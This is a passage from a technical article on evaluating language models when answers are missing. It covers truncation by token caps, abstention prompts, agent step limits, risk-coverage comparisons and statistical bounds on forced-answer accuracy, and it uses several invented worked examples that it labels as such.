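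More consistent errors should make voting less effective, but thinking also leaves fewer errors to correct. With thinking, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight responses were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight responses instead of using one gave about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When only a minority of responses were right, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models fits the idea that consistent errors weaken voting, but the difference could be due to chance.

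Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident responses in a vote, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

Agreement can be high even when accuracy is very poor. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 80%. Accuracy under voting fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the answer options, so some of the agreement came from their position. The 48% is a rough figure because students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions.

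An agreement threshold probably also changes which kinds of error remain. A model that doesn't know that nitro groups replace hydrogen atoms in TNT may answer 8 every time, and that answer will pass the threshold. If the model knows the chemistry but miscounts, it may answer 4 once and 6 the next time, and the threshold will turn those errors into abstentions. The remaining errors would then be mostly conceptual, the reverse of setting B in the earlier chemistry example, where the model itself chose which questions to skip.

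### Searching inside the reasoning

A prompt can also ask the model to do the searching, by trying possibilities, checking each one and backtracking when one fails. The model writes out the whole search in its reasoning, so every failed attempt uses tokens.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma et al., 2026) compares wide and narrow searches on 600 problems from the board game Go, in which the model must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. One prompt listed four possible moves, while the other left the model to search the whole board. Both prompts included an instruction to think through how play might continue. On easy problems, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 was 52.0% accurate with the list and 27.8% accurate without it, averaged over several ways of presenting the board. The next table covers only boards given as text coordinates, for which the paper also reports response lengths.

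| | Right, four moves listed | Right, open search | Average tokens, four moves listed | Average tokens, open search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, easy | 57% | 29% | 24,300 | 31,100 |
| Kimi-K2.5, hard | 33% | 9% | 21,300 | 31,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, easy | 33% | 19% | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, hard | 37% | 5% | 2,000 | 2,600 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to poorly organized search, with models spending too much effort on the wrong moves. For Kimi-K2.5, truncation is probably another cause. Its responses on the hard open problems averaged 31,800 tokens against a cap of about 32,000, so a large share of them almost certainly reached the cap. The paper doesn't report how many responses ended without an answer. Truncation can't explain the drop for DeepSeek-V3.2, which used fewer than 3,000 tokens on average.

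The list also makes lucky guesses much more likely. If Kimi-K2.5 recognized the right move on 11% of the hard problems and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 33% with the list. That 11% is close to its 9% score in open search, so guessing could account for most of the gap. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose plausible wrong moves, which models may have picked more often than they would by chance.

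Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, examined models' search steps by making the models write each step in a fixed notation that software could check. Some failures, such as breaking a puzzle's rules, skipping part of the search or giving a conclusion that contradicted the working, led to wrong answers. Others, such as returning to options already tried, used up tokens.

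One task was to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model tried the same failed calculation several times but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another switched between two ideas about 90 times and used its whole token budget without answering. Both models searched inefficiently, but only the second model's attempt would count as a non-answer.

Lu and colleagues also calculated how skipping branches affects the chance of success. Suppose each solution lies $d$ decisions deep, the model keeps the branch leading to it with probability $q$ at each of $d-1$ decisions, and there are $m$ solutions. The chance of finding at least one is

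$$1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q$ at 0.95 and solutions 20 decisions deep, a model has a 38% chance of finding the solution if there is only one, and a 98% chance of finding at least one if there are eight. At 50 decisions, these chances fall to 8% and 49%. A model can therefore do well on easy problems with several solutions and fail on harder ones while searching in the same way.

The formula assumes ample room, which the paper defines as more than $d \cdot 2^d$ steps. For 20 decisions that is about 21 million steps, far more than any ordinary token cap allows. Under a realistic cap, more careful search can increase non-answers, because a model that checked every branch would often reach the cap before answering, while a model that skipped branches might finish and give a wrong answer.

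Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*. Each of their puzzles shows several 8-bit strings before and after a hidden transformation, and the model must apply the same transformation to a new string. They trained a model to guess which input bits determine the output, check the guess against the examples, and backtrack if two examples contradict it. The model learned this procedure in training rather than from the prompt, but the procedure uses tokens in the same way.

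The model solved 1,540 of 1,602 puzzles, or 96.1%. Of the 62 failures, 30 were truncations at about 7,500 tokens and 29 were hallucinations or mistakes in the search. Non-answers were almost half of the failures but less than 2% of all responses. Solving all 30 truncated puzzles would have raised accuracy to 98.0%, so the model's forced-answer accuracy is probably between 96.1% and 98.0%. The truncated puzzles needed the most backtracking, so the model might have got some of them wrong even with a higher token limit.

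### Agents that run out of steps, time or context

An agent searches by taking actions, such as opening a web page or running a command. The harness sends the task to the model, carries out the action the model chooses and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit. Evaluators may limit the number of steps, the total time or the total tokens, and the model's context window is also a limit.

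These limits can stop the same agent at different points. A step limit counts failed actions as well as useful ones. A time limit also depends on the speed of the provider and of the websites the agent visits. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, each with 30 seconds of model time and 15 seconds of waiting for a tool. The run takes 30 minutes. If a busy provider doubles the model time, the same run takes 50 minutes, and a 45-minute limit would stop it before it finishes.

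Whether an agent reaches its context limit depends on how much text its tools return. In the WideSearch benchmark, agents fill large tables with information from the web. Wong and colleagues kept only tasks that took a person at least ten minutes and ten web pages. If each page is 8,000 tokens, ten pages would use 80,000 tokens before the agent has written any of the table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, and its reference table has 533 rows.

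The result of reaching the step limit depends on the harness. Suppose an agent has found 400 of those concerts, all correctly, when it runs out of steps. If the harness stops the run, the result is a non-answer. If it has the agent submit its unfinished table, the result is gradable but incomplete. WideSearch counts a task as a success only if the whole table is right, so both results would fail. But it also calculates an item-level F1 score, which combines the share of submitted entries that are correct with the share of required entries that the agent found. If each concert counts as one entry, the partial table would score about 86% and the non-answer would score zero.

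In WideSearch's original 2025 tests, the best system completed 5.1% of the tasks and people working alone completed about 20%, but item-level F1 approached 80% when systems had enough retries. The agents could find most individual facts, and the low success rate mainly reflected the difficulty of getting hundreds of entries right in a single table.

A higher step limit would not fix all of these failures. An agent with an incomplete plan may stop with most of its steps unused, and Wong and colleagues also found agents that didn't revise their approach after failed searches. More steps are more likely to help an agent that is still adding correct rows when the harness stops it.

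Long professional tasks are even easier to leave unfinished. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,490 tasks from projects that experts had completed, many of which took days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual machine and saves its results in an output folder, and software scores them from 0 to 1. If the agent reaches a limit, it could earn partial credit if it saved a draft early, but could get zero for the same amount of work if it planned to save everything at the end.

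On the hardest tasks, the average full pass rate was below 1%. The strongest combination tested, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, fully passed fewer than 10% of the hardest tasks and fewer than half of the easiest. Full pass rates don't show whether an agent failed because it ran out of budget or because it finished and delivered faulty work.

Many agent harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, now compact the context before it overflows the window, usually by replacing older material with a summary. The run can then continue, but the summary may leave out a fact the agent needs later, so compaction can turn an unfinished run into a wrong answer. If an evaluator turned compaction on between two tests, the second could have fewer unfinished runs and more wrong answers, even with the same model and step limit.

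## Designing an evaluation that separates settings from competence

A change of settings can turn unfinished runs into wrong answers, or wrong answers into abstentions. The totals before and after show how much each category changed, but not which questions moved from one category to another. To find out, an evaluator has to run the same questions under both settings and compare the results question by question.

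### The same questions under two instructions

The first test uses two prompts. One tells the model to answer every question, guessing if it has to, and the other allows it to say "I don't know". The questions, answer format, temperature, token cap and safeguards stay the same. The cap should be high enough that few responses are cut off.

The following results for 200 questions are invented. Each row is an outcome under the must-answer prompt, and each column is an outcome under the prompt that allows abstaining.

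| Must answer ↓ / may abstain → | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truncated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 110 |
| Wrong | 5 | 35 | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Truncated | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 96 | 42 | 50 | 12 | 200 |

With the option to abstain, right answers fall from 110 to 96 and wrong answers from 70 to 42. The third column shows that the 50 abstentions replaced 16 right answers, 28 wrong ones and two truncations, and that the model abstained on the other four questions even without the option. Of the 44 answers it withheld, 36% would have been right, compared with 61% of all the answers it gave without the option. The model was therefore better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, though it also withheld 16 right ones.

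The answers to nine questions switched between right and wrong, which the option to abstain doesn't explain. The evaluator could run the must-answer prompt a second time to estimate how many switches to expect from sampling alone. On a test with four options, blind guessing on the 44 withheld questions would produce about 11 right answers, so the model may have been able to answer far fewer than 16 without guessing. Sampling each question several times helps identify lucky guesses, because a model that isn't guessing will give the right answer most of the time.

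The test doubles the number of responses. Zong and colleagues used a version that needs fewer responses, requesting a best guess only after an abstention. But the model's "I don't know" is then in its context, which may affect the guess. Şenol instead matched each abstention with the same model's answer from a separate run that required an answer. This avoids any influence from the earlier abstention but adds noise from the second sample.

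Both runs need the same scoring. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B responses with three plausible answer-extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Changing the rule between runs would add transitions to the table that come from the scoring rather than the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators vary prompts and settings to suit their goal, but says scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable.

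### Comparing models at equal coverage

The paired test gives two pairs of coverage and risk values for each model, one at nearly full coverage and one at lower coverage. Risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, or one minus attempted accuracy. An evaluator can get more pairs by stating a different penalty for wrong answers in each run, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If a model abstains at random, the curve is flat, because the answers it gives are no better than the ones it withholds. If it first skips the questions it is most likely to get wrong, risk falls as coverage falls.

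The approach goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters and could reject one instead of guessing. The best rule is to reject a character when the chance of misreading it exceeds some limit $t$. Lowering the limit slightly then rejects only characters with about a $t$ chance of error. If $E$ is the share of all characters that the machine misreads and $R$ the share it rejects, then

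$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t$$

Raising the stated confidence threshold is a useful way to check whether a language model follows it. If the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, the additional answers the model withholds should each have a 25% to 50% chance of being wrong. If only 5% of them were wrong, the model would be withholding too many correct answers.

Curves also make it possible to compare models fairly. The next table gives points on two invented ones.

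| Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 28% |
| 90% | 30% | 22% |
| 80% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% | 15% | 8% |

Model B has a lower risk than model A at every level of coverage, but an evaluator who tested only the default settings could miss this. By default, A answers 60% of the questions and gets 15% of those answers wrong, while B answers 90% and gets 22% wrong. The evaluator might therefore recommend A to someone worried about errors. If B answered only 60% of the questions, 8% of its answers would be wrong, about half of A's rate. The risk-coverage curves of two models can also cross, and then the better model depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

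Similarly, in Şenol's study, DeepSeek Flash looked slightly safer than GPT-5.5 at a confidence threshold of 0.90, with wrong answers on 8.0% of all questions compared with 8.7%. But it answered only 76.0% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 91.9%. When both had to answer every question, DeepSeek Flash's error rate was 17.7% and GPT-5.5's was 10.5%.

Equal coverage also matters when comparing methods. Şenol tested three ways of turning confidence ratings into a decision, using 300 open-ended questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and averaging the results over five models.

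| Method | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 41.2% |
| Critical | 89.5% | 36.2% |
| Adaptive | 86.7% | 34.6% |
| Grounded | 83.0% | 33.0% |

Grounded has the lowest risk because it answers fewer questions. A straight line between the first and last rows gives risks of 36.1% and 34.8% at the other two coverages, almost exactly the measured values, so the three methods lie on nearly the same curve.

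A penalty sweep has two main drawbacks. Each penalty needs its own run, and some models barely respond to a stated penalty, as Moon and Wang and colleagues found, so their points may bunch together. Evaluators can instead collect a confidence rating with each forced answer and remove the least confident answers first. This gives a whole curve from one run, but the curve describes the model combined with a software threshold, not the model's own decisions about when to abstain.

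### Finding a sufficient token cap

The third procedure is to raise the token cap until the results stop changing. An ordinary cap doesn't affect the text generated before the cutoff, so an evaluator can run the questions once with the highest cap, cut the saved responses at various lengths and score them at each length. This doesn't work for a reasoning budget stated in the prompt, because the model's reasoning may change with the budget.

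Verma recommends using a separate set of questions to choose the token cap. The evaluator first decides how much accuracy loss is tolerable, then picks the smallest cap that stays within that limit and has an acceptably low truncation rate. In Verma's results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a tolerance of two percentage points would allow a cap of 512 tokens, while a tolerance of one point would require 1,024. The evaluator needs to test the caps again for each new model, prompt, task or reasoning mode.

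There is usually little reason to choose the smaller cap, since a model that finishes early doesn't use the extra room. Raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the average response by four tokens, and raising it again to 4,096 added three more. But responses that loop use all the extra room. If 2% of responses loop until a cap of 32,768 tokens, they add about 655 tokens to the average. Loops can also produce a misleading plateau in accuracy, so the evaluator should read some of the responses that still reach the cap.

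In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule. They ran each model on each benchmark with a generous cap of about 32,000 tokens, then set the final cap to a round number near the length of the longest response. For Qwen3-4B, this gave 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. The rule suited their study, which compared ways of reasoning at fixed percentages of a model's full budget.

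Setting the cap at the longest response from an earlier run is a fragile way to prevent truncation. If an evaluator repeats a run with the same questions and settings, there is an even chance that the second run will contain a longer response than any in the first. The longest response also depends on the settings. In the same study, it was 12,461 tokens on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.6 and 32,626 at 1.2, where reasoning loops appeared. A cap based on the run at 0.6 would have cut off responses at 1.2. It is safer to set the cap well above the longest response and then check how many responses still reach it.

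If only a few responses are truncated, rerunning just those with a higher cap is reasonable under greedy decoding, because the model should repeat the same opening and then continue. With sampling, it can inflate the score, because the rerun may replace a long response with a short one that is more likely to be right. Suppose 70% of a model's responses to a question are short and are right 80% of the time, while the other 30% are too long for the cap and would be right 40% of the time if they could finish. Accuracy without truncation would be 68%, but rerunning the truncated responses once, with a cap high enough for all of them to finish, would give an expected score of about 76%.

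| What the evaluator does | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts long responses as failures | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
| Lets every response finish | 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% |
| Draws a new response after each truncation | 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 76% |

The last method gives the model a second attempt, and 70% of the time the new response will be short. Continuing the truncated text instead gives the correct 68%. Anthropic suggests either raising the cap or continuing the response, but the two are not equivalent for an evaluator. If continuing isn't possible, such as when the provider hides the reasoning trace, the evaluator should rerun every question with the higher cap.

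How to handle a non-answer also depends on the stop reason. A higher token cap won't help a response that filled the context window. Anthropic suggests retrying with a fallback model after a refusal, but in an evaluation that would change the model under test.

### Varying several settings together

The first three procedures each change one setting, so they can miss an interaction, where the effect of one setting depends on another. The following non-answer rates are invented.

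| | Ample token cap | 1,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2% | 6% |
| Strict JSON | 3% | 30% |

Compared with free text and an ample cap, the strict format alone adds one percentage point to the non-answer rate, and the low cap alone adds four. An evaluator who tested them separately would expect about 7% non-answers from the two together, but the actual rate is 30%. The other 23 points are the interaction. A model that has used most of its tokens on thinking may still have enough left to state the answer in a sentence, but not to complete a JSON object with several fields, and an incomplete object can't be parsed. Fan's results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost many of its JSON answers to truncation, fit this pattern.

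A factorial design tests the settings in every combination. Two wordings, two formats, two temperatures and two length caps make 16 combinations, so 100 questions with five samples each per combination would require 8,000 responses. Simulating the lower cap by cutting saved responses halves the number to generate, to 4,000. Trying a second parser on the saved responses takes almost no extra work.

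Verma found an even larger interaction with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers after a prompt with a chat template, and 75.8% when the software compared the probabilities of the answer letters after a plain prompt with five examples. Comparing probabilities after a chat template gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Neither the template nor the scoring method was a problem by itself. The gap between scoring methods also varied by model, from 56 points for Qwen3-14B to 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

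Repeated samples help to distinguish an interaction from noise. If each rate in the invented table came from one response to each of 100 separate questions, the standard error of the 23-point interaction would be about 5.6 points. An interaction that large would still be clear, but a five-point one would be hard to tell from noise. Using the same questions in every combination usually reduces the error, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Extra samples per question reduce it further, but they can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

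Two wordings are also a small sample of all the ways to write a prompt. When Verma put the same five worked examples in five different orders, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Testing only two of those orders could have shown a difference of one point or 34 points, depending on which two were used.

An evaluator can analyze the results with a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the effects of interest. NIST, the US standards institute, applied this method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An evaluator could extend the method to a factorial design by adding terms for wording, format, temperature and cap, and for their combinations.

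### Common or recommended settings

Evaluators comparing several models also need to decide whether to use the same settings for all of them. If they do, a difference between models can't be due to one having received a better prompt or a higher token cap. Using the same settings also suits a company choosing a model for an existing system with a fixed format and token cap.

The same settings can suit one model and handicap another. For example, some reasoning models loop far more often than others under greedy decoding, so a comparison at temperature zero would partly measure each model's tendency to loop. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise points out that if a prompt doesn't work well on a model, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one.

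Using each provider's recommended settings avoids this and is usually closer to how people use the models. But providers may choose settings that produce high benchmark scores, and one model may get many times more tokens than another, so the evaluator should report the tokens used as well as the score.

In practice, Artificial Analysis mixes the two policies, although one of its stated principles is to evaluate all models under identical conditions.

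| Setting | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 unless the developer recommends another | 0.6 unless the developer recommends another |
| Token cap | 16,384, or less if the model allows less | the most the developer allows |

This is a sensible compromise for a leaderboard because it makes truncation unlikely for the models that write the most. But it also means that a difference between two models' scores can be partly due to different temperatures or token limits.

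Using the same settings for every model is better for finding out which one will work in a particular system, while using each model's recommended settings, with ample room to finish its answer, is better for estimating competence. If the budget allows both, a change in the ranking between them suggests that the ranking depends on the settings.

Evaluators who tune the settings themselves should tune on separate questions from those used for the reported results, and should try the same number of variants for each model. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, then 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves about 40 to 60 questions for the final result. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 6 or 7 percentage points, too large to separate models of similar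 ability. The Network adds that the tuning share can be smaller when the set of questions is large.

### What guidance and harnesses require

Recent guidance covers non-answers better than it covers token caps. The International Network tells evaluators to document temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort, the provider and whether safeguards were on, but its list omits the token cap. It also tells them to read the transcripts of failed runs for refusals and formatting errors, and to categorize the failures. Its guidance builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in January 2026. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to explain how the evaluators checked for refusals that obscure the behaviour they were testing.

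Verma is more specific, requiring every accuracy figure to be reported with the length cap, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the stopping conditions. With these details, readers can at least see whether truncation might explain a low score.

Common harnesses leave most of these choices to the person running the test. UK AISI says that the default token cap in Inspect depends on the model. Its *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* advises against building the temperature or token cap into an evaluation, because the person running it can set them separately. As a result, two people can run evaluations with the same name but very different caps.

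In Inspect's version of AbstentionBench, for example, the user has to specify a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.95 and a cap of 4,000 tokens to match the original paper. UK AISI's *AbstentionBench* gives the results of a run with those settings on Llama 3.1 8B, using at most 100 questions per dataset. On GSM8K, the model abstained on 91% of the questions where it should have, close to the paper's 93%. On the mathematics questions from MMLU, it abstained on 51%, compared with 65% in the paper. Some of that gap may be chance, but it suggests that matching the decoding settings doesn't guarantee the same abstention rate.

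Token limits can also differ in which tokens they count. Inspect's overall token limit for a task counts all tokens by default, including the prompt. UK AISI notes that users can instead count only output tokens, which include reasoning. The difference is large for agents. If an agent's context grows by 5,000 tokens at every step and the harness resends it each time, a limit of 500,000 total tokens runs out on the 14th step. If the agent writes 500 tokens per step, the same limit on output alone would last for 1,000 steps.

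Harnesses also need rules for errors and for agents that give up. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call up to 30 times, reviews any question that still fails, and doesn't publish results where persistent failures have caused problems. If every provider of a proprietary model blocks a question, the score may fall, although Artificial Analysis says the effect is not material. In its AA-Briefcase test of office work, an agent has up to 500 turns and a separate tool for abandoning a task as impossible, so evaluators can use the log to tell an agent that gave up from one that ran out of turns.

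Unreported settings make it hard to explain why two testers get different scores for the same model. The research group Epoch AI attributes such a difference to evaluation settings, but says that testers often don't report their prompt or temperature. Some testers may not know their token cap because they never set one. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, limits responses to about 2,000 tokens unless the user asks for more. A cap of roughly that size halved Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics. When a response reaches the limit, the interface returns the finish reason "length", but the evaluator will see this only if the harness records it.

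## Analysing and reporting results with missing answers

An evaluator can't always rerun a test to recover missing answers. The provider may have retired the model or may block the same questions again, and readers of a published result have only the reported counts. The conclusions those counts can support depend on why the answers are missing.

Under setting B in the chemistry example, the attempted accuracy of 57% is a good estimate for all 1,000 questions only if the model would have been right as often on the 400 it skipped as on the 600 it answered. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. A larger test wouldn't help, because with 10,000 questions the model would skip about 4,000, and the evaluator would know just as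 little about them.

Missing answers in language-model tests tend to fall on hard questions, including some the model can solve. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) compares versions of a model trained with different penalties for wrong answers. A version trained with no penalty almost never abstained, and it solved about a third of the MATH problems that a version trained with a one-point penalty skipped.

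Dropping non-answers can also hide the effect an evaluation is meant to measure. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested three models for bias with questions about Americans and North Koreans who had various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused any. In one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and many bias tests would have discarded those refusals before scoring. Scoring them was misleading too, because a scorer that searches for biased words found almost none in the refusals, which made responses about the group refused more often look less biased. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers.

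### Comparing only the questions that have answers

When an evaluator compares two prompts, the prompts help determine which questions get answered. In JudgeSense, rewording a grader's instructions can change whether it gives a verdict, so Bellibatlu and colleagues call analysing only the answered cases "selection on a post-treatment variable". The same mistake would occur in a drug trial if one drug made the sickest patients drop out and researchers compared only the patients who finished.

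It is safer to compare the prompts only on questions the model answers under both. In the chemistry example, attempted accuracy is 41% under prompt A and 57% under prompt B. If every question the model skips under A is also skipped under B, 600 questions have answers under both. The model gets the same 340 of these right with either prompt, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. But if prompt A had also helped the model solve hard questions that it skips under B, this comparison would miss the improvement.

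JudgeSense includes such a comparison for three Claude models that graded the relevance of medical passages. Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and all three models gave verdicts under both wordings on only 187 of the 250 items. Restricting the analysis to those items changed each model's estimated sensitivity to wording by at most 0.8 percentage points, so the choice of items doesn't explain why the three estimates differ. The restricted analysis doesn't show how Sonnet would have graded the items it refused, so the researchers also calculated worst-case limits. Sonnet's agreement between wordings could be from 48.6% to 74.6%, because 130 of its 500 response pairs remained unresolved.

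Excluding missing answers can also reverse a ranking. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several wordings of 222 questions about language and literature. It compared two versions of Ministral 3 14B, one of which returned no readable text in 35.5% of its responses.

| | Failures score zero, 222 questions | Failures excluded, 199 questions |
|---|---|---|
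| Ministral Reasoning | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Ministral Instruct | 27.9% | 28.3% |

The second column shows that missing output accounts for Reasoning's deficit. It does not show that Reasoning is the better model, because its lead is only 1.5 points and the two scores don't cover the same wordings of the 199 questions. Instruct's score includes every wording, while Reasoning's includes only the wordings it answered.

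When many models are compared, the set of questions they all answered can become small and unrepresentative. Foster and colleagues lost 35 of their 222 questions when they kept only those that all 17 models had answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.4% to 63.4% because this removed questions that it had answered well but another model had left blank.

### Subtracting a model's disagreement with itself

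JudgeSense also accounts for differences that would occur without any rewording. It runs each wording twice, measures the grader's agreement across wordings, and subtracts its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. The following results are for rating a text's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Same rating both times | Reworded prompt | Identical prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct connection | 79.2% | 99.8% | −20.6 points |
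| Claude Haiku 4.5, inside an agent harness | 56.0% | 68.4% | −12.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.6% | 67.0% | −5.4 points |

DeepSeek changed its rating on a third of identical prompts, so it had less agreement to lose when prompts were reworded and seems the least sensitive to wording. Haiku's difference in agreement between identical and reworded prompts also shrank inside the agent harness, where its ratings became less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret this difference when agreement on the identical prompt is below 90%.

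An evaluator can use the same subtraction for non-answers. If rewording the prompt changes whether the model answers on 12% of questions, and rerunning the same wording changes it on 8%, rewording accounts for only about four percentage points. JudgeSense also reports how often a grader refuses under exactly one of two wordings. This captures changes that the total refusal rate can hide when they cancel out.

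### Bounds without assumptions about the missing answers

Even if nothing is known about the missing answers, the counts limit what forced-answer accuracy could be. Let $c$ be the number of right answers, $w$ the wrong ones and $m$ the missing ones, out of $N$ questions. If the answers already given would stay the same, accuracy is lowest when every missing answer would be wrong and highest when every one would be right:

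$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \text{forced-answer accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{c+m}{N}$$

The width of this range is $m/N$, the non-answer rate.

For an error breakdown, let $e$ be the number of observed wrong answers of one type. Suppose $x$ of the missing answers would be wrong, and $y$ of those would be of this type. The type's share of all wrong answers would then be $(e+y)/(w+x)$. This is smallest when all the missing answers would be errors of other types ($x=m$, $y=0$) and largest when they would all be of this type ($x=y=m$):

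$$\frac{e}{w+m} \;\le\; \text{share of this error type} \;\le\; \frac{e+m}{w+m}$$

Setting B has 340 right answers, 260 wrong ones and 400 abstentions, and 60 of the wrong answers are conceptual errors. Forced-answer accuracy is therefore between 34% and 74%, and the conceptual share of errors is between 60/660 and 460/660, or 9% and 70%. The two quantities depend on each other. If accuracy were 74%, all the missing answers would be right, and the conceptual share would stay at the observed 23%.

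The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, later decided that its ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data establish, and that researchers should accept this instead of adding assumptions they can't defend. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. The earlier range of 34% to 57% for setting B assumes that the model would do no better on the skipped questions than on the others. Assuming that it would do equally well gives a single estimate of 57%, but the true figure is 40%.

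The bounds also show why evaluators need to report coverage. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of two models with an accuracy of 85%, one abstaining on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. The 85% must be attempted accuracy, since a model that skips 40% of the questions can't get 85% of them right. Forced-answer accuracy would be between 81% and 86% for the first model and between 51% and 91% for the second.

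Keeping non-answers rare is the simplest way to get a narrow range. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends token caps that truncate fewer than 5% of responses, so truncation would add less than five percentage points to the range's width. In its own tests, 65% of responses to MMLU were truncated. Parse failures on MMLU were also more common for the smallest model (12.4%) than for the largest (5.4%), so counting them as wrong would exaggerate the accuracy gap between the two.

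### Narrowing the range

The most reliable way to narrow the range is to draw a random sample of the skipped questions and tell the model to answer them. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 of the 400 questions skipped under setting B, and the model gets 15 right, makes 60 conceptual errors and 25 slips. Scaling these counts up to all 400 gives the following estimates.

| | No assumptions | After re-asking 100 questions |
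|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer accuracy | 34% to 74% | 40%, plus or minus 2.4 points |
| Conceptual share of wrong answers | 9% to 70% | 50%, plus or minus 5 points |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals. The evaluator has to classify the new errors as well as count them, because if we knew only that 85% of the skipped answers would be wrong, the conceptual share could be anywhere from 10% to 67%.

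This method assumes that the sample is random and that the new instruction doesn't change how well the model can answer. The paired must-answer test also makes the second assumption, but it re-asks every question rather than a sample. If the model still didn't answer 10 of the 100 sampled questions, those 10 would represent about 40 of the original 400 and add four points back to the width of the accuracy range. Giving the skipped questions to a different version of the model, as in *Honesty over Accuracy*, adds the assumption that the two versions have the same knowledge.

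Weighting needs no new responses. The evaluator estimates each question's chance of getting an answer and weights the answered ones by the inverse of that chance. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, judging by other models' results. Under setting B, the model answers 450 easy ones and gets 300 right, and answers 150 hard ones and gets 40 right. Each answered easy question then counts as 500/450, or 1.11 questions, and each hard one as 500/150, or 3.33. The estimated accuracy is

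$$\frac{300 \times 1.11 + 40 \times 3.33}{1000} \approx 47\%$$

This is closer to the true 40% than the unweighted 57%, but still too high. Weighting assumes that within each group, the model would do as well on the questions it skips as on those it answers. In this example, even among questions of similar difficulty, the model is more likely to skip the ones it would get wrong. Weighting also fails if a group has no answers at all, for instance because a provider blocks every question about explosives.

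Another approach is to predict the missing results, perhaps from the question's topic and other models' answers, but this assumes that the prediction model is right. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to combine prediction with weighting in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is valid if at least one of the two is right: the predictions or the estimated chances of an answer. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the method to results that come in related groups, such as several turns of one conversation.

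### Small shares and strict metrics

Even a few non-answers can matter if a metric requires many successes in a row. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models six attempts at every prompt. Of the 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% were truncations and 0.1% were harness errors.

The main metric is the chance that a model gets 16 responses in a row right, four for each of the four prompts in a family. If $c_j$ of the six responses to prompt $j$ are right, the family's score is

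$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

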